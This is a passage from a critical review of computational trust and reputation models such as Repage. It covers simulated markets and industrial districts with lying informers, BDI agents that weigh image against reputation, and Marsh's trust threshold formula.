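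The paper is inconsistent about whether an agent can change its biases. When describing the architecture, Sabater and colleagues write that biases "are not static rules" and that an agent can modify them based on experience. In their conclusion, they write that the biases and the analyzer's rules are static and that they hope to add learning later. The conclusion describes the program as it was in 2006. In that version, a buyer whose informers were always right could raise its opinion of each of them, but its rule favouring its own experience over all reports would stay the same.

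A fixed bias against reports limits the damage from copied opinions, but it also makes the agent slow to benefit from honest, independent informers. The larger effect depends on how many informers lie and how often they copy one another, and a designer who sets the bias by hand has to guess both in advance.

### Later ways of representing uncertainty

A year after Repage appeared, two of its designers returned to these numbers in *Representation and Aggregation of Social Evaluations in Computational Trust and Reputation Models* (Sabater Mir and Paolucci, 2007). They set out basic requirements for representing and combining evaluations, and compared existing models against them. They then proposed two ways of dealing with uncertainty in Repage and tried both on examples.

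The 2006 version has a flaw in how it represents uncertainty. An evaluation can be uncertain because its weights are spread out or because its strength is low, and the difference matters to someone like Anna. If John's work has been excellent on some days and terrible on others, she has good evidence that he is unpredictable, which is a reason to avoid him. If she knows nothing about him, she may want to try him. But Repage flattens weak evaluations until they look almost the same as strong evaluations with evenly spread weights. A flat evaluation also has no effect when Repage combines it with others, so a friend's well-founded report that John is completely unpredictable would not change the result.

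Pinyol and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities. In their example, "very bad" means a product quality below 20 and "bad" means one between 20 and 40. A seller with an image of {0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0} then has a 0.8 probability of delivering a product with a quality below 20. They leave out the strength when they pass evaluations to the agent's reasoning, and they allow any number of levels. Pinyol also wrote rules for converting evaluations between the formats of different trust models, so that agents with different models can exchange them. For each format, Pinyol calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

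Reading the weights as probabilities makes them easier to use in planning but does not fit well with multiplication. Multiplying is correct if the seller has one fixed quality that the buyer is trying to find out, but wrong if the weights are supposed to give the proportion of good and bad deliveries. Suppose a seller's products are very good six times out of ten and good the other four. If each purchase has a strength of 1, the six very good outcomes favour "very good" over "good" by 6⁶ to 1, and the four good outcomes favour "good" by 6⁴ to 1. Together they favour "very good" by 6² to 1, or 36 to 1. Repage would therefore give "very good" a weight of about 0.97, and a buyer who read this as a probability would expect a very good product almost every time. Counting the outcomes would give the correct figure, 0.6.

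## Whether reputation helps buyers find good sellers

Repage can store a rumour without accepting it, and its designers expected this to help an agent choose better partners. They tested the idea in two versions of a simulated market. In one, buyers could share only their own images of sellers. In the other, they could also pass on what people say about sellers. *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner Selection with Lies and Retaliation* (Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues, 2008) reports the main comparison.

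### A market where good sellers sell out

The market has 25 buyers, who use Repage, and 100 sellers, who only hand over the goods. Each seller offers a constant quality between 1 and 100 and starts with a stock of 50 items. The market runs for 100 turns. In each turn, a buyer asks another buyer one question, answers the questions it receives and buys one item. When a seller sells out, it leaves, and a similar seller with a new name takes its place.

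Limited stock keeps information about sellers valuable. Quattrociocchi and Conte point out that if sellers never ran out, every buyer would eventually find a good one and stay there, after which nothing in the experiment would change. Limited stock also gives buyers a reason to keep a good seller to themselves.

Pinyol and colleagues varied the share of good sellers from 1% to 50%. They also made 0%, 25% or 50% of the buyers cheaters, who lie when they answer questions. They ran each condition ten times. The Rome group calls this kind of lying "informational cheating", to distinguish it from cheating over goods.

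A rough calculation suggests that talk can help when good sellers are rare. Suppose only one of the 100 sellers is good, and buyers try sellers at random until they find it. If they never talk, each has a 1% chance of finding it in any turn, and those who succeed keep buying there until the stock runs out about 21 turns later. About one purchase in ten is then good. If the first buyer to find the seller can immediately tell all the others, the 25 buyers empty its stock in two turns and then need four or five turns, on average, to find its replacement. About three purchases in ten are then good. But if half the sellers are good, a buyer working alone makes only one bad purchase per search, on average, so talk can hardly improve its results.

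### How buyers answer one another

A buyer can ask how reliable another buyer is as an informer, or it can ask for the name of a good or bad seller. The answer depends on what the buyer being asked knows, what it thinks of the buyer asking, and which kinds of message the experiment allows.

| Situation of the buyer who answers | If buyers exchange only images | If buyers also exchange reputations |
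|---|---|---|
| It has a firmly supported image | It sends the image | It sends the image |
| It has a weakly supported image | It answers "I don't know" | It sends the evaluation as a reputation |
| It has no image but has heard a reputation | (Does not arise) | It passes on the reputation |
| It has neither | It answers "I don't know" | It answers "I don't know" |
| It considers the one asking a bad informer | It answers "I don't know", whatever it knows | It sends the opposite of what it knows, as a reputation |

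A cheater follows the same steps but reverses every evaluation before sending it.

The second row follows from the theory of commitment, so buyers who fear retaliation send an image only if they are sure of it. Pinyol and colleagues could make the buyers more cautious by raising the threshold for how sure they have to be.

The same row also shows where the rumours in this market come from. A buyer who has tried a seller once and liked the goods can report that people call the seller good, even though nobody has said so yet. Many of these reputations are therefore a buyer's own tentative opinion presented as what others say, unlike the rumour Anna heard about her dentist.

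A buyer first looks for a seller of whom it has a good image. If it finds none and the experiment includes reputation, it looks for a seller with a good reputation. Otherwise it tries an unknown seller, which it also does occasionally to explore the market.

### Where reputation made a difference

When good sellers were scarce and nobody lied, buyers who exchanged both images and reputations obtained better goods than buyers who exchanged only images. When half the sellers were good, the two groups did equally well. Cheaters reduced the advantage of reputation, and with 50% cheaters most of it was gone.

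These results make sense because a buyer that finds the only good seller in the market has just a weak image of it after one purchase. If the buyer can only send images, it won't tell others about the seller until it has bought there a few more times, and by then the stock may be running low. If it can also send a reputation, it can tell them at once. This helps less when half the sellers are good, because buyers don't need the tip, or when half the buyers lie, because a tip from an unknown informer is as likely to be false as true.

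Ten runs are few for the condition with only one good seller, because the result depends heavily on how early a buyer finds that seller. But the advantage of reputation is unlikely to be luck. It shrank as good sellers became more common, as expected if it came from buyers sharing their discoveries.

### Extra information that the rules build in

A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the two markets differ in how much buyers can tell one another, as well as in the kinds of message they can send. An unsure buyer says nothing useful in the image-only market but shares what it knows in the market with reputation. Buyers in the second market would probably do better whatever the extra messages were called.

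Pinyol and colleagues explained that they built the limit on images into their experiment to follow the theory of commitment. The experiment therefore shows what happens if people keep uncertain opinions to themselves, but it does not test whether they do.

Later summaries left out this qualification. In 2006, Sabater and colleagues predicted that evaluations would soon stop circulating if agents passed on only what they believed. In 2017, Giardini and colleagues cited the 2008 simulation as having shown this. But buyers in the image-only market stopped communicating because they were programmed to. Pinyol and colleagues based the simulation's rules on the prediction, so its results cannot confirm it.

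Evidence about people only partly supports the rule. Hedging does not fully protect speakers, so an unsure person has some reason to keep quiet. But most of the gossip in the Dutch text-message study was first-hand, so people evidently still share their own impressions.

Another version of the market could separate the two explanations. In it, image-only buyers would also send their weak images and say how weak they are, as in "I bought from her once and it was fine, but I'm not sure". Repage could handle such messages without much change, since it already stores a strength with every evaluation. If these buyers did as well as the buyers with reputation, the advantage in the original experiment came from the amount of information, but if they did worse, reputation would have an advantage beyond the amount of information it provides.

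Buyers might do better with images alone when there are cheaters, because Repage checks informers only on the images they send. A buyer who receives a hedged but false image can learn not to rely on that informer, but if the same falsehood arrives as a rumour, the buyer learns only that the rumour was wrong about the seller.

Another version could test the prediction by replacing the fixed threshold with learning. Buyers would weigh what they gain by answering against the retaliation they expect, and adjust as they see what happens. If they stopped sending images and turned to rumours, that shift would follow from what they had learned. It would depend on how harshly buyers retaliate and how often honest images turn out to be wrong.

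Giardini and colleagues also cite a later study in which Nardin and colleagues compared Repage with other trust models. Agents in that study mostly benefited from a more expressive language for exchanging evaluations. This result fits either explanation, since "I'm not sure, but I think she is good" is also more expressive than "I don't know".

The group did rebuild one part of the market. In *Grounding Reputation Experiments. A Replication of a Simple Market with Image Exchange*, di Salvatore, Pinyol and colleagues (2007) used NetLogo, a widely used programming language for such simulations, to compare buyers who relied on their own experience with buyers who also exchanged images. An independent program is a useful check, as the food-grid simulations showed, but this one left out reputation, so it could not show whether rumours add anything to images.

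### Fewer buyers who do not know

Quattrociocchi, Paolucci and Conte ran further experiments in the same kind of market, with 15 buyers and 100 sellers. Quattrociocchi and Conte reviewed these experiments in 2011. In one experiment, buyers reached the same average quality with or without reputation, but faster with it.

With images only, the number of good sellers that buyers discovered each turn rose and fell in waves. Quattrociocchi and Conte explain that once buyers have found a good seller, they all buy from it until its stock runs out, and then have to start a slow new search. With reputation the number was steadier, presumably because buyers had already heard about other good sellers by the time they needed one. Quattrociocchi and Conte conclude that reputation has a stabilising effect.

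A buyer who needs steady supplies would value this stability, but it did not raise average quality. Pinyol and colleagues, by contrast, reported a lasting advantage when good sellers were scarce. Market conditions may explain the difference, since the 2008 experiment also produced equal quality when good sellers were common.

Another experiment measured uncertainty by counting how often buyers answered "I don't know" over 100 turns. With images only, the count rose quickly and stayed high, but with reputation it began to fall after some turns and ended lower. Quattrociocchi and Conte consider this a confirmation of the theory, under which groups that exchange only images should remain uncertain.

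But buyers gave this answer only if they had neither a complete image nor a reputation to report. Adding reputation gives them something else to report, so the count should fall even if the rumours are worthless. Suppose one buyer invents a bad reputation for a seller and fourteen others repeat it. All fifteen now have an answer about that seller, so the market is less uncertain by this measure, although nobody has learned anything. A better measure would compare what buyers say about sellers with the quality the sellers actually deliver, and count wrong answers separately from missing ones.

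### When informers lie

Reputation does the most harm when many informers lie. Quattrociocchi, Paolucci and Conte (2009), in *On the effects of informational cheating on social evaluations*, used Repage to study how false information affects agents' evaluations. In the experiments that Quattrociocchi and Conte review, the researchers varied the share of lying informers from 0% to 100% and measured average quality after the market had settled.

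Buyers got higher quality with reputation than with images alone as long as no more than about 60% of informers lied. Above that level the advantage disappeared. Quality also fell more with reputation as the number of liars grew. Quattrociocchi and Conte explain that rumours spread faster than images, so buyers learn the truth sooner when most informers are honest, but falsehoods spread widely through the market when most are not.

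Simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern, in which more reports help a buyer judge a seller if most reports are true, but do harm if most are false. Suppose each report is false with a probability equal to the share of liars. With 25% liars, one report is right 75% of the time, and the majority of five independent reports is right about 90% of the time. With 60% liars, one report is right 40% of the time, and the majority of five only about 32%.

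In this example the turning point is 50%. Buyers in the simulation also learn from their own purchases and discount informers whose images proved wrong, which may explain why reputation kept its advantage slightly past that point. But honest buyers repeat liars' rumours in good faith, which pushes the turning point down, because false reports can then outnumber true ones even when liars are in the minority. The exact figure of 60% therefore probably depends more on this market than on reputation in general.

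These experiments contributed to eRep, whose final report describes the project's purpose as providing guidelines for people who design reputation systems for auction sites, discussion forums and social networks. The partners printed 400 copies of their booklet for companies, policymakers and researchers, and held a conference on reputation at Gargonza in Tuscany in March 2009. They also released improved versions of Repage and of the simulated market, which would make it easier for others to run the missing comparison with hedged images.

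The share of liars is hard for auction site designers to use as a guide, because they don't know it in advance. Their design may also change it, since a site that makes it easy to spread rumours without consequences may attract more people who want to spread false ones.

### Firms in an industrial district

The Italian project SOCRATE extended the comparison from shoppers to firms in industrial districts. These districts are local clusters of specialised firms that supply one another and whose owners often know each other socially. According to LABSS's *SOCRATE*, the project planned to compare case studies of real firms with simulation results. *A model for simulating reputation dynamics in industrial districts* (Giardini, Di Tosto and Conte, 2008) introduced the simulation, and Di Tosto describes it at length.

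The simulated district has 300 firms in three layers. The top layer consists of 60 firms that sell the finished product. They buy components from 120 firms in the middle layer, which buy raw materials from another 120 firms at the bottom. Each firm has a fixed quality between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and a supplier below the average counts as bad. A firm's profit is

*U* = *F* · *Q* − *K*,

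where *Q* is the supplier's quality, *K* is the price of the component (750 euros) and *F* is a constant that converts quality into money. If *F* is 1000 euros, for example, a firm earns 150 euros with a supplier of quality 0.9 and loses 150 euros with one of quality 0.6.

When a firm needs a supplier, it first tries the best one it already knows. If that supplier is busy, it asks a tenth of the other firms in its own layer for a recommendation and takes the supplier that most of them name. If this fails too, it picks an unfamiliar supplier at random. This order fits the sociologist Mark Granovetter's observation, quoted by Di Tosto, that people settle for general information about someone only when they have nothing better.

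An honest informer recommends the best supplier it knows, and a cheater recommends the worst. Firms have a motive to cheat because a supplier can serve only one customer per turn. A firm that shares the name of a good supplier may find that supplier busy next time, while a cheater still benefits from what honest firms tell it.

Di Tosto compared three conditions over 300 turns, with ten runs each in the basic comparison. In the first, firms could not talk. In the second, they exchanged images, so they knew who was behind each recommendation. If a recommended supplier was bad, the firm classed the informers as cheaters, ignored them from then on and gave them false recommendations when they asked for advice. In the third, firms exchanged reputations, so they could not tell who had made the evaluation and did not retaliate. The share of cheaters varied from 0% to 100%.

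Average quality rose faster when firms exchanged images than when each had to test suppliers alone, although cheaters did great damage. With reputation, the district could in the long run tolerate fairly high percentages of cheaters without losing much quality.

Reputation did better than image when firms had to compete harder for suppliers. When Di Tosto reduced the top layer to 30 firms, with 135 in each of the other layers, firms did equally well exchanging either one. With 90 firms in the top layer and 105 in each of the others, exchanging reputation produced better results in the long run. Only about 52 of the 105 suppliers in the middle layer are above average in that version, so at least 38 of the 90 firms cannot get a good one in any given turn. A firm is therefore less likely to find its favourite supplier free and has to rely more on advice.

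In 2017, Giardini and colleagues summarised these results more favourably. They wrote that quality was higher with reputation than with image at the same percentages of cheating, but did not mention that the difference disappeared when suppliers were plentiful.

### What retaliation does to the comparison

The advantage of reputation in the district seems to come largely from the absence of retaliation. Di Tosto gives the same explanation, that reputation prevented a general round of punishment that would have lowered profits. But firms in the reputation condition don't retaliate because the rules forbid it, not because they decide against it.

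Di Tosto measures success by average quality, which includes the purchases of cheaters. When honest firms mislead known cheaters, the cheaters buy from worse suppliers and the average for the whole district falls. Part of reputation's apparent advantage may therefore come from cheaters going unpunished. This makes it odd that Giardini and colleagues conclude from SOCRATE that reputation is useful for punishing cheaters. Showing whether honest firms benefit would require reporting their profits separately, as Castelfranchi and colleagues did for norm followers.

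A good control would be a district in which firms exchange images but never retaliate, so they give honest advice to everyone, including firms that have misled them. If this district did as well as the one with reputation, the benefit would come from not retaliating, and firms could get it without hiding anyone's identity. This district might even do better, because its firms would know who had lied to them and could ignore those firms' advice.

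The 2008 market simulation makes a different assumption about retaliation. Buyers who can send only images retaliate by refusing to answer, while buyers who can send reputations retaliate with false rumours. Reputation makes retaliation more harmful in the market but removes it in the district. Both assumptions are compatible with the theory, because if nobody can hold a speaker responsible for a rumour, the victim of a false rumour has no one to punish, but someone with a grudge can also start one safely. Which effect is larger would depend on how many people hold grudges and how often they act on them, and neither simulation lets the agents decide this themselves.

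The simulations fix the number of cheaters in advance and compare image with reputation at the same number. In a real district, a firm has more reason to lie about a supplier it wants to keep if it knows nobody can trace its advice. If 25% of firms lied when others could identify them and 50% lied when others could not, the simulations should compare image with 25% cheaters to reputation with 50%. In the market simulated by Pinyol and colleagues, reputation had already lost most of its lead over image when 50% of buyers lied in both conditions.

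## How an agent reasons and argues from image and reputation

Repage leaves the choice of partner to the rest of the agent, so the experimenters gave the buyers in the 2008 market a fixed order of preference for choosing sellers. But a sensible choice also depends on what the agent needs. A slow supplier of excellent wine suits a restaurant with a full cellar, but not one that has to serve a banquet tomorrow.

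Isaac Pinyol, Jordi Sabater-Mir, Pilar Dellunde and Mario Paolucci designed an agent that makes such choices by reasoning from its evaluations and goals. In *Cognitive Social Evaluations for Multi-Context BDI Agents*, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir described a first version that used only image. They complained that most agents treat their trust model as a black box that returns a number without the evidence behind it.

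### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many designers give an agent separate beliefs, desires and intentions, an approach called BDI that Rao and Georgeff formalised in 1991. Beliefs describe the world as the agent sees it, desires are the results it would like, and intentions are what it has decided to do. In Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's lottery example, people may want very much to win, but they know that a ticket rarely wins, so they expect little satisfaction from buying one and may not bother.

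The agent gives each desire a strength between 0 and 1. It also has negative desires, for results it wants to avoid. To calculate the satisfaction or dissatisfaction it can expect from an action, it multiplies the strength of a desire by the probability that the action will bring about the result. The expected satisfaction minus the expected dissatisfaction is the strength of its intention to act, and it carries out the strongest intention.

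Reasoning about probabilities follows different rules from reasoning about desires, so the agent handles them separately in a multi-context system. Each context is a store of statements with its own logic, and bridge rules carry information from one context to another. For example, if the agent desires excellent wine and believes that Alice would probably deliver it, a bridge rule adds the desire to get it by buying from Alice. The six contexts are beliefs, desires, intentions, Repage, a planner that lists possible actions and their requirements, and a communication context that receives messages and carries out actions. A designer can replace one context without rewriting the others.

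### From an evaluation to a belief about what will happen

*Pragmatic-Strategic Reputation-Based Decisions in BDI Agents* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2009) extended the design to reputation. Suppose Repage contains the image Img(*j*, seller, [0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0]). To use it, the agent has to know which action goes with the role (for a seller, buying from *j*) and what quality each label stands for. A bridge rule then turns each weight into a statement such as "if I buy from *j*, the quality will be below 20 with probability 0.8".

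If the same five weights are *j*'s reputation, the agent instead believes that people say these things.

The agent can also combine evaluations of one seller in different roles. In an example by Pinyol and colleagues, a buyer believes that Bob's goods will be good or very good with probability 0.9 and will arrive within five days with probability 0.5. The buyer multiplies these to get a probability of 0.45 that both will happen. This is correct only if quality and delivery time are independent. The true probability could be as high as 0.5 if Bob's badly made goods tend to arrive late, or as low as 0.4 if they tend to arrive on time.

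### When the agent believes what people say

The agent still needs a rule that connects what people say to what it believes. Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and Dellunde studied several such rules in *Probabilistic Dynamic Belief Logic for Image and Reputation*. Let B(φ) mean that Anna believes φ, and S(φ) that everyone in her group has said φ. If φ is "John is a bad dentist", B(φ) is her image of him and B(S(φ)) is her belief about his reputation.

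Anna trusts everybody if she believes S(φ) → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever everyone says is true. In this logic, anyone who believes an implication and its first half must also believe its second half. So as soon as Anna believes S(φ), she believes φ, and every reputation she hears of becomes an image. Pinyol and colleagues call this a collapse of image and reputation. The axiom makes the paradox of sociality precise, since an agent that accepts it does not need a separate record of reputation.

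They also define an honest agent, who believes everything she says, and a consistent one, who never says the opposite of something she has said. Honest agents are always consistent. If Anna is honest and has said that John is good, she believes it. Her beliefs do not contradict each other, so she does not believe the opposite and cannot have said it. However, under another axiom, once an agent has said something, it remains true that she has said it, so an honest agent can never change her mind about anything she has told someone.

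The definition of S causes a bigger problem. In the theory, a reputation exists if most members of a group would confirm the talk, but here S(φ) requires every member, including Anna, to have said φ. If she believes that John has a bad reputation, she must believe that she has called him bad herself. If she also knows that she is honest, she must think he is bad. Taken literally, this logic removes the distinction between image and reputation for the honest sceptics the theory is about.

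Anna might also trust what people say only partly. In *Metareasoning and Social Evaluations in Cognitive Agents*, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir let her believe with probability *g* that it is true. If people say that John will do a bad filling with probability 0.8 and *g* is 0.5, she believes it with a probability of at least 0.4. But a high *g* can lead to contradictions. In their example, a buyer's image of Alice is "very bad" with a probability of at least 0.9, while Alice's reputation is "very good" with a probability of at least 0.5. A fully trusting buyer would have to accept both probabilities, which add up to more than 1.

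In their 2012 paper, Pinyol and colleagues avoid these problems by treating S as a simple label for talk in the group and taking a weighted average. If the image gives a result probability *p*ᴇ and the reputation gives it *p*ₛ, the agent believes in the result with probability

*p* = (δᴇ*p*ᴇ + δₛ*p*ₛ) / (δᴇ + δₛ).

The weights δᴇ and δₛ define five types of agent, from those that use only image to those that use only reputation. An agent can also have different weights for different roles. For example, a buyer that can't judge wine might rely on a merchant's reputation for quality but on its own experience for delivery times.

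This solution changes what "image" means. In Conte and Paolucci's theory, an agent believes its images, so the agent cannot have an image and ignore it. Here, Repage's image is only evidence, and the final average is closer to what Conte and Paolucci call an image.

Averaging also brings back the fault that led Repage's designers to reject it. A buyer may be 85% sure, based on its image of a supplier, that the supplier's wine will be excellent, when nobody has said anything about the supplier. If the buyer fills in the missing reputation with an even spread over four quality levels, and gives image a weight of 7 and reputation a weight of 3, its confidence drops to 67%.

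### Ordering wine for a restaurant

Pinyol and colleagues demonstrate the agent with an example in which it manages a small restaurant and orders wine from four suppliers. Alice charges 1000, Bob 900, Charlie 400 and Debra 1300. The manager cares mostly about quality.

| Result | Strength of the desire |
|---|---|
| Excellent wine for less than 1350 | 0.9 |
| Good wine for less than 800 | 0.9 |
| Any wine | 0.75 |
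| Poor wine | −1 |
| Average wine | −0.8 |
| Delivery after 6 to 10 days | −0.4 |
| Delivery after 11 days or more | −0.4 |

(The paper lists 0.7 for any wine and −0.5 for the longest delivery time, but its early results follow from the values in the table.)

At first she knows nothing about the suppliers, so she gives each of the four quality levels a probability of 0.25 and each of the five delivery times 0.2. Her expected dissatisfaction with any supplier is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.61. The chance of excellent wine is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to her, which is too little to justify an order. But she is certain to get some wine, which is worth 0.75 to her, so ordering has a net value of 0.75 − 0.61 = 0.14. She can't afford Debra and the other three suppliers tie, so she picks one of them at random.

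The buyer picks Charlie, who delivers within a day, but the wine is not very good. Next time she tries Alice, whose wine is excellent but slow to arrive. The buyer's intention to buy excellent wine from Alice is now 0.365, and she orders from Alice again.

Then she has to supply a birthday banquet at short notice. Her strongest desire, at 0.9, is now for delivery within a day, and she hardly minds poor or average wine (−0.2 each). Late delivery matters more than before, at −0.7 for 6 to 10 days and −0.8 for longer. Her image of Charlie, unchanged since she dropped him, gives a 0.45 chance of delivery within a day, 0.4 each for poor and average wine, and 0.1 for each of the two late deliveries. The expected satisfaction is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and the expected dissatisfaction is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.31. The difference of 0.095 is small, but no other supplier scores above zero, so she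 orders from Charlie.

After the banquet the manager's old desires return, but Alice is on holiday. The manager has heard that Bob's wine is excellent, and what she heard earlier about Charlie matched her own experience, so she relies on reputation alone and orders from Bob. The wine is average. With values running from poor to excellent, her image of Bob is now [0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1], while his reputation is still [0, 0, 0.05, 0.95]. The next table shows how each type of agent would handle this conflict. Only the second row uses weights from the paper.

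| Weight of image : reputation | Chance of excellent wine from Bob | Intention to buy from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 : 3 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 : 5 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 3 : 7 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0 : 10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Alice would score about a third in every row, so the manager returns to her unless reputation counts for clearly more than the manager's own experience. In the last case, the manager's budget rises to 2000, and she slightly prefers Debra, whom she has never bought from, because people say Debra's wine is excellent and arrives within a day.

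The rule that forms intentions is biased toward rejection because it compares each positive desire individually with all the negative ones combined. Suppose a supplier offers two benefits, each with an expected satisfaction of 0.4, and one drawback with an expected dissatisfaction of 0.5. The agent rejects this supplier, although the benefits together outweigh the drawback. Expected utility in decision theory, to which Pinyol and colleagues compare their calculation, would count both benefits.

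### Learning how much to rely on talk

The manager's switch to reputation was a decision about how to reason. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir automated this decision with a simple rule. The agent compares its own images of sellers with the same sellers' reputations, and trusts what others say more if the two agree and less if they don't.

They tested this with one buyer, ten sellers and five informants, running each condition ten times. Each turn, the buyer made one purchase and heard five reports about reputation. When all the informants were honest, a buyer that fully believed them was significantly more satisfied from about the tenth turn than one that ignored them. When they all lied, believing them made the buyer worse off almost from the start. In both cases, a buyer that adjusted its trust ended up close to the better of the two fixed strategies.

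Pinyol and Sabater-Mir found no significant difference between the adjusting buyer's results and the best possible result, but ten runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate one. They also tested only the two extremes, where a single level of trust for all talk is enough. If two of the five informants lie, the buyer would do better to find out which two. The rule does let the buyer notice when rumours in general are unreliable, a check that Repage lacks.

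### Evaluating partners by a norm

The same design can measure how well a partner follows a norm. Pinyol, Centeno and colleagues, in *Norms Evaluation through Reputation Mechanisms for BDI Agents*, added a seventh context for norms. Some are organisational norms, which everyone knows and an authority enforces. Others are personal norms, which describe how an agent wants others to treat it and are enforced by that agent.

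Their example is a pub owner in a market where suppliers must deliver within seven days. Because a delivery after eight days is less serious than one after twenty, the owner sorts deliveries into four classes: under 7 days, 7 to under 9, 9 to under 15, and 15 or more. The norms of Sim-Norm, by contrast, divided agents into cheaters and norm followers. Repage turns a supplier's record into a probability for each class, such as [0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0].

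How much the owner minds a late delivery depends on her desires, so she can use the same evaluation of the supplier whether she insists on the norm one week or accepts delivery within ten days another week. But the classes have to match her desires, and in the paper they don't. She cannot find the chance of delivery within ten days from a class that runs from 9 to 15.

Pinyol and colleagues had not yet simulated this version, and they assumed the agent already had its norms. Their work therefore also leaves open Squazzoni's question of how a group acquires a norm.

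### A shared vocabulary

Agents can compare evaluations only if they share an understanding of what an evaluation means. In *Arguing about reputation. The LRep language*, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir use an ontology for this, which is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. An evaluation has a target, a context (a skill, a standard or a norm) and a value, and may also have a source and a strength. A voice is an evaluation that someone passes on, so it can also have a gossiper and a recipient. An image contains an evaluation, while a reputation contains a voice.

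The ontology also classes images and shared voices as simple beliefs, whose holder accepts the evaluation, and reputations and shared evaluations as meta-beliefs, whose holder need not accept it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper on Repage, in which a shared evaluation was a special case of image and a shared voice was a step towards reputation. Two programs that followed different papers could therefore misinterpret each other's evaluations on the distinction the ontology is meant to preserve.

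LRep is a language built on this ontology. A message in LRep consists of a claim and an optional justification. For example, an agent can say that its image of John as a seller is very good because it has had at least 20 very good experiences with him, which is more convincing than the same claim backed by two experiences or none. Speakers give a minimum number so that they can be truthful without being exact.

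The listener can ask the speaker for the reasons behind an evaluation. In one of Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's examples, an agent hears that Laura is a very good informant and asks why. The speaker replies that Laura called Debra a very bad seller and John a very good one, and that it agrees with her on both. When asked again, the speaker says it has dealt with Debra at least three times and with John at least twice. If the listener's own dealings with the two sellers had the opposite results, it can ignore the praise of Laura. If it has never met either seller, it can try them or ask somebody else.

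Justifications that name their sources could also keep Repage from counting a copied opinion twice. However, a gossiper who has to name a source loses some of the protection of hearsay, and a group whose members all ask for sources may hear fewer rumours, true and false. LRep lets the speaker choose how much detail to give, so a cautious speaker can still decline to answer.

Agents that use different trust models need a translator as well as a vocabulary. SOARI, a service by Luis Nardin and colleagues, translates evaluations between such agents, so each can keep its own model. In a later comparison, Nardin and colleagues found that a more expressive language was beneficial. The benefit may be smaller for an agent that stores a single score, because it has to merge everything it hears into that score.

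### Arguing about an evaluation

In many trust models, the speaker calculates a measure of reliability and attaches it to each evaluation. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2013), in *Arguing about social evaluations*, point out that this can mislead the listener because evaluations are subjective. Suppose a buyer who cares only about quality has dealt with a seller 50 times and rates the seller very good, with high reliability. The buyer is sincere and has plenty of evidence, but the evaluation doesn't help a listener who needs the goods by Friday.

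According to Pinyol's 2011 monograph, the recipient of an evaluation can judge its reliability through a structured dialogue between two agents, in which one defends the evaluation and the other challenges it. Each argument can attack an earlier one, and some attacks are stronger than others. The recipient arranges the arguments in a tree and uses it, along with what it already knows, to decide whether the evaluation is reliable. In the example of the 50 purchases, the recipient could ask what the evaluation is based on, learn that it doesn't cover delivery, and reject it for its own purposes.

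Pinyol tested this in a simulated market with buyers who cared about quality and buyers who cared about delivery time, in proportions of 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80. Some buyers first gained experience of the market in a preparatory phase, and Pinyol varied how many took part and how long it lasted. He then compared buyers who could argue with buyers who could not. When both groups started from the same data, the buyers who argued always did better.

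This is a fairer test than the earlier market experiments because both groups start with the same data. In those experiments, buyers who used reputation also had more to tell one another. But arguing still gives the listener more information than a bare evaluation. A speaker who sent separate ratings for quality and delivery might provide much of the same benefit without dialogue. The advantage also depends on honest answers. A liar can invent 20 good experiences as easily as one good rating, and the listener can only check the story against what it already knows.

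### The price of more elaborate reasoning

An agent of this kind has much more to compute than one that compares scores. For each supplier, it needs a probability for every statement about quality, whether the statement names one level or a combination such as "good or excellent". Four quality levels give 15 statements, five delivery times give 31, and pairing each quality statement with each delivery statement gives 465. A third criterion with five levels would raise the number to 14,415.

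Pinyol and colleagues avoid most of this work by having their program, written in the logic programming language Prolog, work backwards from the question of what to do and derive only the statements it needs. To make this possible, they restricted the logic to simple if-then rules and left the effects of that simplification for later study. The program also chooses one action at a time, so it cannot plan to place a small order with Debra first and a large one if the wine is good.

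The designer has to set by hand what each label means in each role, which action belongs to the role, how strong each desire is, and how much weight reputation gets. Pinyol and colleagues admit that setting the weight of reputation in advance is difficult because it requires precise knowledge of the society. An agent can learn this weight, as the buyer with five informants did, but the other settings stay as the designer left them. In the wine example, a small change in those settings could change the manager's first order, which depends on a margin of only 0.14. With the desires as the paper lists them, the margin would be 0.07.

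There is little evidence that the extra reasoning leads to better decisions, and it comes from simulations. The seven wine orders show how the agent works, but the designers chose the outcome of each delivery. A short program that multiplied the same probabilities by the same desires would have ordered from the same suppliers. The logic is more useful if the agent has to explain its choice or change how it reasons, and a fair test would compare it with the short program on tasks that require either.

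The design also leaves out one of the theory's three kinds of decision, which is whether and how to pass an evaluation on to others. The restaurant manager can work out whom to buy from, and with LRep she could explain her opinion of Bob to anyone who asked. But none of the bridge rules covers when to warn another restaurant about him, or whether to present the warning as her own opinion or as something people say.

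## Trust models that combine the evidence into one score

Most trust models keep one score for each partner, which combines the agent's own opinion of the partner with what others say. Giardini and colleagues criticize these models for reducing different experiences and pieces of information to "a single accumulator". But the designers want to estimate how likely a partner is to keep a promise, and for that purpose what others say is just more evidence. In a 2013 review, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir likewise described reputation models as ways to aggregate information for choosing partners.

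### Marsh's threshold

Stephen Marsh's model relies on an agent's own experience. The textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* organises the model around how much trust an agent has in a situation and how much it needs.

Trust runs from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. Marsh excluded +1 because someone who trusts blindly has stopped considering the evidence. Let *T* be the agent's general trust in a partner, *U* the usefulness of the deal, *I* its importance, *R* its perceived risk and *C* the partner's perceived competence. The agent goes ahead if

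*U* · *I* · *T* > *I* · *R* / (*C* + *T*).

The left side is the trust the agent has in this situation, and the right side is the trust it needs. With *T* = 0.5, *C* = 0.6, *U* = 0.8, *I* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.4, the agent has 0.32 and needs 0.29, so it accepts. If the risk *R* rises to 0.6, it needs 0.44 and refuses.

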